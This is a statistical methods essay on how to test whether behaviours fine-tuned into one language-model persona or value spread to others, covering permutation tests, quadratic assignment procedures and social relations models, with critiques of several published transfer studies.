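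A permutation test's p-value is exact only if, under the null hypothesis, shuffling does not change the data's probability distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) accordingly treats permutation tests as tests of exchangeability. So the choice of shuffle determines which null hypothesis is tested, even if the researcher meant to test a different one.

We can find the null hypothesis a shuffle tests by tracking where it moves pairs of cells. For example, Nerdy to Default and Nerdy to Professional share a row, so their covariance is the source variance. If a shuffle can move them into different rows, where cells have no such covariance, the distribution stays the same only if the source variance is zero. The same reasoning for the other kinds of pairs gives the following table.

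| What the researcher shuffles | What must be true for an exact test | What a rejection can mean |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | No source effects, recipient effects or mutual transfer | The grid has some structure |
| Cells within each column | No source effects or mutual transfer | Sources differ, or links are mutual |
| The two cells of each pair | Each persona spreads as much as it takes up, and no link favours one direction | Some personas spread more than they take up, or particular links run one way |
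| Persona labels, on rows and columns together | The labels in one grid say nothing about the other grid | The two grids are related in some way |

### Shuffling the cells of one grid

A transfer grid will nearly always fail the first test, because personas differ in something. *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data* (Farine and Carter, 2021) describes the same problem in biology. Researchers shuffle raw observations of animals to simulate a population that mixes at random, and take a small p-value as evidence for a specific link, such as relatives spending more time together. The small p-value only shows that the animals have some social preferences. In some of the paper's simulations, this kind of test gave a false positive for the specific link more than 30% of the time.

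Shuffling within columns is much better for testing whether sources differ. Each recipient keeps its own set of scores, so a very receptive persona stays receptive in every shuffle. The logic is the same as in an experiment that gives each person several treatments, with recipients as the people and sources as the treatments. *Repeated Measures Analysis of Variance via Randomization* explains that if the treatments do nothing, each person's scores can be swapped across treatments. Ignoring the columns would waste information. McCullagh shows that for a comparison within blocks, which here are the columns, resampling without regard to the blocks gives a misleadingly large variance, while shuffling within them gives the right one.

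Mutual transfer spoils the exactness, because Nerdy to Default and Default to Nerdy lie in different columns and the shuffles separate them. The damage is easy to work out. If sources don't differ, the variance of the estimated source effects is larger than the shuffles suggest by a factor of:

1 + mutual transfer / (n − 1)

The factor is 1.05 for 15 personas and 1.24 for four when mutual transfer is 0.73, the value Koster et al. found for advice between colleagues. The test then rejects slightly too often with 15 personas and noticeably too often with four. If links tend to run one way, it rejects too rarely.

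Luck in training is a bigger worry, because a lucky run looks like a strong source. With two runs for each of six personas, the researcher can instead estimate one source effect per run and shuffle the 12 estimates among the personas. There are 10,395 ways to group 12 runs into pairs, and if runs under the same persona are no more alike than other runs, the observed pairing should look like any other.

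### Swapping the two directions of a pair

To test whether the roles of source and recipient are interchangeable, a researcher can swap the scores for A to B and B to A, deciding by a coin toss for each pair. A swap reverses the sign of the difference between the two scores. If persona A is a strong source and a poor recipient, most of the differences in its favour will be positive, and independent coin tosses won't reproduce that. So the null hypothesis requires each persona's source effect to equal its recipient effect, which is much stronger than requiring sources and recipients to vary by the same amount. (Swapping every pair at once would test the weaker claim, but a single grid then has only two arrangements, so the p-value could never fall below 0.5.)

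In Kenny's six-by-six textbook grid, for example, subtracting each column total from the matching row total gives 10, −12, 1, 2, −7 and 6 for personas A to F. The squares of these differences add up to 334. Across all 32,768 combinations of swaps, the sum averages 234 with a standard deviation of 115. The observed sum is less than one standard deviation above that average, so there is little sign that some personas spread more than they take up.

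The same swaps can detect links that favour one direction if the test uses a different statistic. Suppose a researcher predicts that habits pass from helpful personas to villains more easily than they pass back, and uses the average difference in that direction as the statistic. The average could be high because helpful personas are strong sources and poor recipients in general, or because these particular links favour that direction. A small p-value doesn't distinguish the two. Subtracting the source and recipient effects before swapping focuses the test on the links but makes it approximate. No version can detect an unpredicted asymmetry in a single pair, because swapping changes the sign of a difference but not its size.

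Luck in training affects this test too, because a good run under A raises A's row but not its column.

### Testing variances without shuffling

Psychologists have mostly tested the variances and covariances of the social relations model with formulas. *Significance testing for round-robin data* (Lashley, 1995) compared six methods in simulations covering eight sets of population effects, two distributions and two group sizes. A test based on work by Bond and Lashley was the best general choice. A widely used t-test was also acceptable when a study had several round robins. Four behaviours tested on the same 15 personas would not count as several round robins, because the personas' effects may carry over from one behaviour to the next.

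Mutual transfer has a simple exact test if the effects are normally distributed. For the textbook grid, the variance calculation gave 1.689 from the sums of the pairwise effects (9 degrees of freedom) and 3.067 from their differences (10 degrees of freedom). If the pairwise covariance is zero, both numbers estimate the same variance, and their ratio follows an F distribution. The ratio is 1.82, with a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.4, which is consistent with chance.

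Koster and colleagues use Bayesian estimates, and call a regression coefficient significant if it is more than 1.96 times its posterior standard deviation. Their source–recipient correlation of 0.34 has a standard deviation of 0.21, so the ratio is 1.6, below that threshold. The rule doesn't work for variances, because Bayesian estimates of a variance are always positive.

### Relabelling the personas

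To test whether two grids are related, the researcher keeps one fixed and shuffles the persona labels on the other. If Default and Professional swap labels, their rows swap places and so do their columns. This is the quadratic assignment procedure (QAP), which grew out of a test Mantel published in 1967. As Dekker and Krause (2026) point out in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, source and recipient effects move with the labels, so every relabelled grid has the same dependence within rows and columns as the original.

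In this invented example, each cell shows how strongly goblin mentions spread, followed by how strongly flattery spreads.

| Trained under | Nerdy | Default | Professional | Pirate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | – | 5 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Default | 4 / 2 | – | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Professional | 2 / 1 | 3 / 1 | – | 1 / 0 |
| Pirate | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – |

The correlation between the two sets of 12 scores is 0.95. Relabelling doesn't change the average or spread of either set, so we can compare the sums of the products instead of the correlations. The observed sum is 50. Four personas can be labelled in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and the other 23 labellings give sums between 20 and 47. The observed sum is the highest of the 24, so the p-value is 1/24, or 0.042.

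Four personas allow only 24 relabellings, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.042, however closely the two behaviours match. A standard correlation test that treats the 12 cells as independent would give a p-value of about three in a million. Six personas allow 720 relabellings and a smallest p-value of 0.0014. Fifteen allow over a trillion, so the smallest p-value depends on how many random relabellings are run, and a p-value below 0.0001 needs at least 10,000.

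The example also shows that the test can reject mainly because of source and recipient effects. Most of the match between the grids comes from Nerdy being a strong source of both habits and Pirate being a weak one. Source and recipient effects account for 15.0 of the 16.2 points by which the sum exceeds its average over all relabellings. If we subtract those effects from both grids and compare only the pairwise effects, the correlation is 0.71, and four of the 24 relabellings give a correlation at least that high, so the p-value rises to 0.17. The first test is enough for checking whether the grids agree, but checking whether the same pairs share both habits requires the second.

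*Common permutation methods in animal social network analysis* (Hart, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations of two unrelated networks of 20 animals, in which each animal's own tendencies affected all its scores. Ordinary regression falsely found a relationship between the networks in 37.0% of the simulations. Relabelling did so in 6.4%, close to the intended 5%, and a regression with a term for each animal did so in only 0.6%. Relabelling and adding a term for each animal are therefore both ways of allowing for shared animals.

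#### Categories of personas

Relabelling also tests whether transfer is stronger within categories, because categories can be written as a grid with a 1 for each pair in the same category and a 0 for every other pair. Source and recipient effects cancel in every relabelling if the categories are equal in size. If the sizes differ, the researcher should subtract these effects first.

Suppose the six textbook personas form two categories of three. There are only ten ways to divide them, so each division appears in 72 of the 720 relabellings. The division into A, C, D and B, E, F has the highest within-category average, 4.67, compared with 3.72 between categories. Even if the researcher had chosen this division in advance, the p-value would be 1/10, or 0.1. Fifteen personas can be divided into three categories of five in 126,126 ways, enough to allow very small p-values.

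#### Independence is more than zero correlation

Shi and Ding (2024), in *Asymptotic theory for the quadratic assignment procedure*, distinguish two null hypotheses for a pair of symmetric grids. The strong null is that the characteristics behind one grid are independent of those behind the other, and the weak null is that the correlation between the grids is zero. A relabelling test is exact for the strong null, but it can fail for the weak null when the test statistic is a plain correlation, even in large grids.

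To see why, suppose each persona has one score for goblins and one for flattery, and each cell in a behaviour's grid is the sum of its two personas' scores for that behaviour. Half the personas score zero on both behaviours. The other half score +√2 or −√2 on each, with independent signs. The two grids are uncorrelated, but the same personas have extreme scores in both. By Shi and Ding's formulas, the true variance of the correlation is twice the variance under relabelling, so in a large grid a 5% test would reject about 17% of the time.

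They solve this by dividing the correlation by a standard error that allows for shared units, and recalculating both in every relabelling. The test remains exact for the strong null hypothesis and becomes valid in large samples for the weak one. With 15 personas this standard error will be imprecise, but it seems worth using when a few personas are much more extreme than the rest.

### The p-value for distance from the default

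Zhao and colleagues report a permutation p-value below 0.0001 for the correlation between narrowness and a prompt's distance from the default persona. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They justify the averaging by calling each dataset independent. They do not describe the shuffle in the main text or the appendices, and they promise to release the code later.

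The details matter because the four correlations share one set of distances, which Zhao and colleagues measured before any fine-tuning. The training prompts also overlap almost completely, since the paper lists 16 and uses 15 for each behaviour, so any two behaviours have at least 14 in common. The training examples and runs differ between datasets, but a prompt that limits the spread of goblin behaviour to other personas may well limit the spread of flattery too.

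The null hypothesis is that distance is unrelated to narrowness, but it allows the same prompts to be narrow for all four behaviours. A valid shuffle therefore reassigns the 15 distances once and uses that reassignment for all four behaviours, which keeps each prompt's four narrowness scores together. Shuffling separately for each behaviour would break up those scores and add the unwanted assumption that narrowness for one behaviour is unrelated to narrowness for another. Dekker and Krause relabel each network independently, but their networks are separate.

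Under random shuffling, one correlation across n prompts has a variance of exactly 1/(n − 1). For the average of four, let c be the average correlation between the narrowness scores of two behaviours:

variance with separate shuffles = 1 / [4(n − 1)]

variance with one common shuffle = (1 + 3c) / [4(n − 1)]

With 15 prompts, separate shuffles give a standard deviation of 0.13 for any c. A common shuffle gives 0.21 if c is 0.5 and 0.27 if c is 1.

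The published averages also put a lower limit on c. Because all four correlations use the same distances, their average can't exceed √[(1 + 3c)/4]. If the prompts are the same for each behaviour, an average of 0.72 requires c to be at least 0.36, and an average of 0.59 requires at least 0.13. Averages this high therefore show that the four datasets are not independent in the sense that matters here.

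This table shows roughly what p-values a common shuffle would give, using the standard t approximation for a correlation across 15 prompts.

| Agreement between behaviours (c) | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Below 0.00001 | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 0.00004 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.0006 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| (Separate shuffles, any c) | Below 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

For Qwen, the published p-value could come from a common shuffle if c is below about 0.65. For Llama, c would have to be below about 0.33. Zhao and colleagues could settle this by publishing the 60 narrowness scores and 15 distances for each model. I suspect the Llama p-value is too small, but the correlation would still be significant at the 5% level in every row of the table.

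The two models don't provide fully independent evidence, since both use the same prompts. An average can also hide a weak result for one behaviour. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations vary in strength between datasets and don't claim a linear relationship in each one.

### When both grids have structure of their own

Relabelling fails when personas fall into families and both the similarity grid and the transfer grid reflect those families. Suppose the villains readily pick up habits from each other and also happen to have long system prompts. Similarity in prompt length will then match transfer, even if length has no effect. After relabelling, the group with long prompts no longer coincides with the villains, so relabelled grids rarely match the transfer grid as well as the original does. The test will therefore report a relationship between length and transfer.

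Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, measured this problem for variables on a map. They simulated two unrelated variables at 50 sites, each changing gradually from place to place, so nearby sites had similar values of both. With the most gradual variation, a test that should have rejected the null hypothesis 5% of the time did so 25% to 40% of the time. The error rate rose with more sites, reaching 55% with 200. It was 27.5% when they paired the real elevations of 196 places in Cameroon with an unrelated simulated variable as patchy as infection with a parasitic worm.

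The test worked when at least one of the two variables had no spatial structure. Controlling for a linear effect of the distance between sites hardly helped, because the variables' spatial patterns were much more complicated than that.

Hart and colleagues found a milder version in social networks. When small cliques influenced both sets of scores, the error rate of relabelling rose from 6.4% to 19.5%. The error rate of the regression with a term for each animal stayed at 5.4% in that simulation. However, the regression had no term for cliques, so it may not do as well with other kinds of families.

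If the researcher knows the families, one remedy is to relabel only within them, so that villains trade labels only with other villains. The test then checks whether the grids are related beyond what the families explain. In a small grid, this leaves few possible relabellings. Two families of three allow only 6 × 6 = 36, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.028. Three families of five allow 1,728,000.

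Shuffling Zhao and colleagues' distances across all prompts treats a counsellor persona as interchangeable with a string of random text or an instruction about how to do a task. If the random text and task instructions are both far from the default and narrow for reasons unrelated to distance, they could produce much of the correlation. Shuffling distances only among the roles would test whether the correlation holds for personas in the usual sense.

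## Does similarity between two personas predict transfer between them?

If trained behaviours spread more readily between similar personas, a developer could find the risky pairs before fine-tuning anything. Measuring how similar 50 personas are only requires running the model, whereas a transfer grid requires 50 fine-tuned copies. Zhao and colleagues' distances only compare each persona with the default, but finding the risky pairs this way would require a similarity score for every pair.

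Liu and colleagues ran what appears to be the largest test, but the 49 rows and 66 columns of their grids are values instead of personas. The values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone, come from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The study used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 and two training methods, with one grid for each pairing of a model and a method, or eight in all.

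One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate 5,000 answers that follow the value. The other, direct preference optimisation, trains it on 4,000 pairs of answers to favour the one in each pair that fits the value better.

The tests are scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener who has read conflicting advice demands a simple yes or no on pruning roses before a frost, which seems to set directness against caution. A judge model scores how far the answer follows each value, and the average over a value's scenarios is its score, from 0 to 1. If a value scores a before training and a′ afterwards, the cell of the grid is:

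(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a

(a′ − a) / a if a′ is lower than a

An older version of the formula always divided by 1 − a, which exaggerated falls from a high starting point. A fall from 0.95 to 0.70 comes out as −5 under the old formula and −0.26 under the new one.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the grids from how similar the values are. The simplest method compares short text descriptions of the values. A better one compares persona vectors. To get the vector for a value, the researchers average the model's internal activity when answers follow the value and subtract the average when answers oppose it. The similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

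Across the eight grids, persona-vector similarity had a rank correlation of about 0.45 with transfer, compared with 0.05 for similarity between text descriptions. Using the same text model to embed example answers instead of descriptions closed much of that gap. The similarity of two values' descriptions is apparently a poor guide to how similarly they make a model behave.

### What a correlation over all cells can hide

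Each of these correlations is calculated across the whole grid, so it mixes source, recipient and pairwise effects. Each cell in this invented example shows transfer in percentage points, followed by similarity.

| Trained under | Nerdy | Default | Professional | Pirate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | – | 34 / 0.7 | 28 / 0.5 | 20 / 0.3 |
| Default | 30 / 0.7 | – | 28 / 0.6 | 20 / 0.4 |
| Professional | 18 / 0.5 | 22 / 0.6 | – | 8 / 0.2 |
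| Pirate | 10 / 0.3 | 14 / 0.4 | 8 / 0.2 | – |

Similarity and transfer have a correlation of 0.90, even though there are no pairwise effects. Every transfer score is exactly 20 plus a source effect and a recipient effect. The correlation arises because Pirate, which is unlike the other personas, is a weak source and a poor recipient, while Default, which is like them, is strong in both roles. A developer who used this correlation to look for dangerous pairs would be misled, because no particular pairing adds anything to the transfer score.

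The same thing happens when researchers compare two transfer grids. If both have the same total variance, the correlation between them is:

(source covariance + recipient covariance + pairwise covariance) / total variance

Each covariance here is between one grid's effects and the other's. Suppose each of two grids has source, recipient and pairwise variances of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If the grids have the same source and recipient effects but unrelated pairwise effects, they still correlate at 0.5.

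This matters for one of Liu and colleagues' main findings, that values spread in similar ways in different models. The correlation between their eight grids averages 0.76 overall, about 0.91 between grids from the same training method and 0.65 between grids from different methods. The next table shows what 0.91 and 0.65 would imply about pairwise effects if the two grids being compared had the same source effects and the same recipient effects.

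| Share of variance from source and recipient effects | Pairwise correlation, same method | Pairwise correlation, different methods |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 65% | 0.74 | 0.00 |

So grids from the same method very likely share pairwise effects, unless these effects are a tiny part of the variance. Grids from different methods may share none. Subtracting each grid's source and recipient effects before correlating the grids would settle this, and the data already exist.

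Supervised fine-tuning probably creates large recipient effects in this study. It starts from base models with no assistant training, so learning to answer like an assistant should itself raise some values and lower others, whichever value the examples demonstrate. Preference training starts from a model that has already had some value-neutral instruction training, which removes much of this problem.

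The correlation of 0.45 for persona vectors is just as ambiguous, because it could greatly overstate or understate how well similarity predicts pairwise effects. Suppose source and recipient effects make up half the variance of the transfer grid, in the proportions above, and half the variance in similarity comes from some values being close to all the others. If those values also have the largest source and recipient effects, the correlation could reach 0.47 without similarity predicting any pairwise effect. But if a value's overall closeness to the others is unrelated to transfer, a correlation of 0.45 means that similarity predicts pairwise effects very well, with a correlation of 0.9.

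Liu and colleagues come closest to separating the two when they test a taxonomy that uses persona vectors to sort values into four groups. They first normalise each column of the transfer grids, which should remove differences between recipients. They then test whether values in the same group have more similar rows than values in 2,000 random groupings of the same sizes. The persona-vector groups beat the average random grouping by 2.61 standard deviations, compared with 1.62 and 0.95 for two existing taxonomies. This is decent evidence that similar values affect the same recipients, which is different from spreading to each other.

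### How mutual is transfer between values?

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict any difference between transfer from A to B and transfer from B to A. To measure how much this limits prediction, Liu and colleagues correlated each grid with a symmetrised version of itself, in which both directions of a pair presumably have their average score. The correlation averaged 0.89, which is the highest any symmetric measure could achieve.

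That ceiling also gives a rough estimate of how similar the two directions are. If reversed cells have a correlation of c, the correlation between a cell and the average of its pair is:

r = √[(1 + c) / 2]

Setting r to 0.89 gives a c of about 0.58. The individual ceilings run from 0.86 to 0.92, which give c values of 0.48 and 0.69. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for ranks. The 17 values that have columns but no rows are also a problem, because their cells have no reverse. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they handled these cells. If they left them unchanged, about a quarter of all cells were correlated with themselves, and c would be nearer 0.44.

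This is not yet an estimate of mutual transfer, because strong sources that are also ready recipients make reversed cells alike too:

c = (pairwise covariance + 2 × source–recipient covariance) / total variance

If the source, recipient and pairwise variances are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, a c of 0.58 is consistent with mutual transfer anywhere from 0.36 to 1. Mutual transfer is 0.36 if the strongest sources are always the most receptive recipients, and 1 if source strength and receptiveness are only weakly related.

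Random variation between training runs can't explain much of the gap between 0.45 and the ceiling of 0.89. Each base model had its own training runs, so this variation would lower the correlation between their grids, yet grids from the same method still correlate at 0.91 across base models. Run noise therefore probably accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. Persona vectors seem to miss a lot of real structure in the grids, and better example answers may not help much. For preference training, extracting the vectors from the actual training pairs gave only a small improvement that was not statistically significant.

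The noise was worse in a pilot described in the *May research note* (2026). The pilot used nine rules, such as not telling white lies, so its grid had only 72 off-diagonal cells. Repeating the experiment with different splits of the data gave grids that correlated at about 0.8. By the usual formula for noisy measurements, even a perfect predictor of the underlying effects could then correlate with a measured grid at only about √0.8, or 0.89. Persona vectors reached 0.32, and a grid from a different model reached 0.63.

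In both studies, the best predictor of one model's grid is another model's grid. In the larger study, the preference-training grid from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model correlated at 0.93 with the one from the 32-billion-parameter version. A developer who can build the grid on a small model should probably do that instead of relying on similarity. However, much of this correlation, too, could come from recipient effects.

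### When two columns share a test

Each of Liu and colleagues' 11,188 scenarios counts towards two columns, and a choice that supports one value goes against the other. If the wording of a scenario about directness and caution happens to favour directness, it raises one column and lowers the other. A persona grid normally wouldn't have this dependence between columns.

The effect is tiny for any two columns, because a value appears in about 340 scenarios and shares only five or six of them with any particular opponent, but it adds up across a row. If an answer's scores for the two opposing values always sum to 1 (0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, for example), the rises and falls after training must cancel across all 66 columns, apart from differences in how many scenarios each value has, so training can't make a model follow all the values more.

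There can therefore be almost no source effects on the scale of raw differences. If training a value raises it by 17 points, the average in one of the grids, the other 65 values must fall by an average of about 0.3 points each. The actual score divides rises and falls by different amounts, which allows some source effects. Still, Liu and colleagues found that the score ranks cells almost exactly as raw differences do, with a correlation of 0.97.

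This makes the reversed cells more informative. If sources barely differ, the source–recipient covariance must be close to zero, so the similarity between the two directions of a pair must come from mutual transfer. Pairwise effects must then make up at least 58% of the variance, or 44% on the more cautious reading of the ceiling. This evidence is indirect, but it is probably the best in the published numbers that particular pairs of values are linked. However, this design can't show whether some values are strong sources in general, which is often what a developer most wants to know about personas.

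The shared scenarios also affect how one should calculate intervals. Liu and colleagues report 95% intervals for their correlations, but in the caption they explain only that the intervals come from bootstrapping. In another caption they mention "bootstrapped steerability metrics", meaning the scores in the cells. They may have resampled the cells, or resampled scenarios and recalculated the scores. Neither method would resample whole values. Their published code should show which method they used.

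The width of the interval could depend heavily on which unit is treated as independent. Treating the 3,185 off-diagonal cells as independent gives an interval of about ±0.03 around 0.45. If the grid carried only as much information as 49 independent values, the interval would be about ±0.22. The right width is probably in between, and a persona bootstrap over the values would estimate it better. The gap between 0.45 and 0.05 should hold at either width, but smaller gaps between methods might not. A bootstrap over scenarios is also useful, provided each scenario keeps both its scores and counts in both columns.

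A related problem affects an experiment in which Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on sets of six values. Models whose six values had more similar persona vectors were better at returning to those values after the researchers inserted a contrary answer into the conversation (a rank correlation of 0.43, p = 0.0005). But the 64 sets draw on the same 49 values, so each value appears in about eight sets. If a few values are both central and easy for a model to retain, sets containing them will look coherent and robust even if how well the six values fit together doesn't matter.

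### Similar in one broad way

Even with source and recipient effects removed, a correlation between similarity and transfer doesn't show that detailed similarity matters. Suppose half the values in a grid are about caution and half are about helpfulness. Training on any cautious value raises the cautious ones by 10 points and lowers the helpful ones by 10, and training on any helpful value does the reverse. Each value's average effect, as source or recipient, is then close to zero, so nearly all the variation in the grid is pairwise. Labelling each value as cautious or helpful would be enough to predict all of it, and persona vectors would predict it well just by reflecting that label.

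Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) found something very similar in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*. They studied how post-training datasets change a model's ranking of 265 values, using queries that force a choice between two values. For some values, the most favourable answers were consistently refusals. How readily a model refuses could largely explain the rankings of many leading models, and changes in the rankings often followed the same pattern. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the test to avoid refusals, the values still tended to move together along a line from safe to unsafe.

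Their value vectors also had a large part in common. Predictions from only the few main directions of variation were sometimes slightly better than predictions from the full vectors. Sun and colleagues conclude that a simpler underlying factor may explain much of their methods' success.

Several of Liu and colleagues' values concern caution and several concern not refusing or moralising, so the same factor may well account for part of their 0.45. The prediction would still be useful to a developer who only needs to know which values will fall when a model becomes more cautious. But showing that the vectors predict which of two equally cautious values will gain more would require evidence from within the cautious group.

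### Better ways to test similarity

The most direct improvement is a regression that gives every persona its own source and recipient effect:

cell(i, j) = mean + β × similarity(i, j) + source(i) + recipient(j) + pairwise(i, j)

The coefficient β measures how much transfer rises with similarity. If the source and recipient effects are fixed, meaning that the regression estimates a separate number for each source and each recipient, β depends only on how much more or less alike each pair is than its two members' average similarities would predict. In the invented Pirate example, every pair is exactly as alike as those averages predict, so the regression can't estimate β. This is the correct result because the example contains no evidence about pairs.

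Hoff treats these effects as random in what he calls a social relations regression. This gives more precise estimates, but β may then include some of the differences between personas. If central personas are strong sources, β will be too high. Adding each persona's average similarity as a predictor mostly corrects this.

#### Relabelling with other predictors

Shuffling persona labels can test β without assuming normally distributed effects, but it needs care when there are several predictors. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether similarity predicts transfer beyond the effect of both personas being villains. Shuffling the labels on the transfer grid would break transfer's link with villainy as well as with similarity. Shuffling the labels on the similarity grid would break the connection between the two predictors, which exists because villains resemble each other.

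The usual solution goes by the name of multiple regression quadratic assignment procedure, or MRQAP, with double semi-partialing:

1. Regress similarity on all the other predictors, including the source and recipient terms, and keep the residuals. These are the part of similarity that nothing else explains.
2. Shuffle the persona labels on the residuals, moving rows and columns together.
3. Regress transfer on the shuffled residuals and the other predictors, and record the t-statistic for the residuals (the coefficient divided by its standard error).
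4. Repeat many times and compare the results with the t-statistic from the unshuffled residuals.

The residuals average zero in every row and column. Relabelling the personas preserves these averages, so it can't reintroduce source or recipient effects. A guide for biologists, *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis*, says that both theory and practice favour this approach over other permutation methods.

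Researchers use MRQAP on varied data. *Longitudinal multiplexity and structural constraints of online emergency collaborative networks* used it to show that organisations' online ties before a typhoon predicted their ties during the response, after controlling for the tendency of similar organisations to form ties. *Depressive symptoms are associated with social isolation in face-to-face interaction networks* chose it partly because the outcome was how long two people interacted, and many network models handle only whether a tie exists. Transfer scores are continuous too, like these durations.

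Liu and colleagues used a relabelling test to compare persona vectors between two models, but they don't report one for the relationship between similarity and transfer. They have the data for one, because supervised fine-tuning covered all 66 values and four of their grids are therefore available as complete squares, with 4,290 off-diagonal cells each.

#### Allowing for clusters

MRQAP has the same weakness as simpler relabelling tests when similarity and transfer both follow families of personas. If a researcher can name the families, they can go into the regression. If not, Hoff's additive and multiplicative effects model can estimate them from the grid:

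cell(i, j) = mean + β × similarity(i, j) + source(i) + recipient(j) + u(i) · v(j) + pairwise(i, j)

Here u(i) lists the source's positions on a few hidden traits, and v(j) lists the recipient's. The dot means multiplying the positions trait by trait and adding the products. The example of cautious and helpful values needs only one trait. Cautious values are at +1 and helpful values are at −1, so the product is positive for two values in the same group and negative for two values in different groups.

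In Hoff's trade data, the coefficient for the distance between countries was −0.064 in the social relations regression. It shrank to −0.041 when Hoff added two hidden traits, but was still about eleven times its standard error. Roughly a third of the apparent effect of distance was due to wider patterns in who trades with whom.

β may be smaller in this model even if similarity matters, because the hidden traits may be exactly what persona vectors measure and would then account for part of similarity's effect. It's worth fitting the model with and without the traits. Without them, β shows whether similarity predicts pairwise effects at all, and with them, whether it adds anything beyond the few broad divisions the traits describe. Only similarity is available for a persona that nobody has trained or tested yet, because the traits are estimated from the grid.

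#### Similar pairs may also be more mutual

Even if similarity doesn't raise transfer, it could make transfer more symmetrical. For example, a habit might pass equally well in both directions between two helpful personas, but mostly one way between a helper and a villain. The standard social relations model can't represent this difference because it uses a single figure for mutual transfer across all pairs.

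Koster (2020), in *Dyadic Reciprocity as a Function of Covariates*, proposes a version that can, for data that consist of counts out of a total. It estimates a variance for whatever the two directions of a pair have in common, and lets that variance change with a predictor x, such as similarity:

mutual transfer(x) = shared variance(x) / [shared variance(x) + other variance + 3.29]

The 3.29 is the variance of yes-or-no answers on the log-odds scale. If the other variance is 0.7 and the shared variance rises from 1 for dissimilar personas to 3 for similar ones, mutual transfer rises from 0.20 to 0.43. The formula can't produce a negative value, so it's unsuitable where links tend to run one way, and Koster suggests a different approach there. It also needs two parameters for every pair, and a small persona grid would probably provide too little data to estimate them.

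### A baseline for every pair

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* controls for similarity when it tests probes across a grid of seven personas in Gemma-3-27B. A probe trained on one persona would score well on another with similar tastes even if it only repeated the preferences it was trained on. The study therefore subtracts the correlation between the two personas' actual preferences as a baseline.

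The probe's predictions beat the baseline in all 42 ordered pairs. The most striking case is an evil persona whose preferences correlate at −0.146 with the default Assistant's. The Assistant's probe still predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.243, which is 0.389 above the baseline.

Subtracting the baseline assumes that transfer rises one for one with similarity. If it rises by only half as much, dissimilar pairs will seem to transfer unusually well. Suppose transfer is 0.40 plus half the correlation in preferences. A pair with a correlation of 0.5 then scores 0.65, which is 0.15 above its baseline. A pair with a correlation of −0.1 scores 0.35, which is 0.45 above its baseline, even though neither pair has a pairwise effect beyond similarity. The evil persona's large excess over its baseline is therefore hard to interpret, although it is still informative that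 its preferences can be predicted at all when they run against the Assistant's. A regression would estimate the slope instead of fixing it at 1.

The baseline is the same in both directions, so subtracting it doesn't change the asymmetries. These are large, with a median gap of 0.19 between the two directions of a pair, compared with an average transfer score of about 0.44. No symmetric measure of similarity could predict those gaps.

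Much of the asymmetry seems to come from source and recipient effects. The contrarian persona's probe transferred best at every layer tested, although it was the worst at predicting its own persona. The slacker's probe predicted its own persona best and transferred worst. The largest asymmetry, 0.45, was between the evil persona and the mathematician, and the evil persona was the hardest to predict in general. The next three largest all involved the contrarian. The published heat map gives all 42 scores, so a reader could separate out the source and recipient effects and check how much of the asymmetry remains in particular pairs.

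The study also shows that how much transfer one would predict depends heavily on the similarity measure. The probes transferred fairly well even though their directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. A researcher who judged similarity from those directions would have expected hardly any transfer.

None of these results involved fine-tuning, which may weaken the link. When the researchers fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, into a sadist, probes barely transferred between the sadist and the default Assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, a probe from the ordinary model beat the baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters. The poor transfer with the sadist could therefore be due to the larger model, the kind of training it received, or fine-tuning itself.

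## How many personas are needed, and how far do the results reach?

The precision of a source variance depends mainly on how many personas the grid contains. If source effects follow a normal distribution and dominate the grid, the standard error of their estimated variance, as a share of the variance itself, is about:

relative standard error ≈ √[2 / (n − 1)]

Three of the sizes in this table come from published grids. The probe study had seven personas, Zhao and colleagues trained under 15 prompts for each behaviour, and Liu and colleagues trained on 49 values.

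| Personas | Relative standard error | 95% interval, as multiples of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 58% | 0.4 to 4.8 |
| 15 | 38% | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| 49 | 20% | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Pairwise effects make the variance estimates somewhat less precise, because they add to the spread of the estimated source effects. In the running example (15 personas, with source, recipient and pairwise variances of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5), the relative standard error is 41% for the source variance and 51% for the recipient variance.

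Thousands of test prompts barely change these figures. Suppose noise in single cells accounts for 0.10 of the pairwise variance, and the researcher removes all of it by collecting unlimited answers. The relative standard error for sources falls from 41.2% to 40.5%. Adding a sixteenth persona brings it down to 39.6%. More prompts give a sharper picture of the same 15 personas, but the uncertainty comes from not knowing how different another 15 would have been. (Recipient effects still need a reasonable number of distinct prompts.)

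Small grids are better at detecting differences than at measuring them. Suppose the source variance is only 0.05, the pairwise variance is 0.5, and there is no mutual transfer or random variation from training. A test at the 5% level that first removes the column effects would detect the source variance about a fifth of the time with seven personas, three-quarters of the time with 15, and nearly always with 30. But with 15 personas, the estimate of that variance would still have a relative standard error of about 65%.

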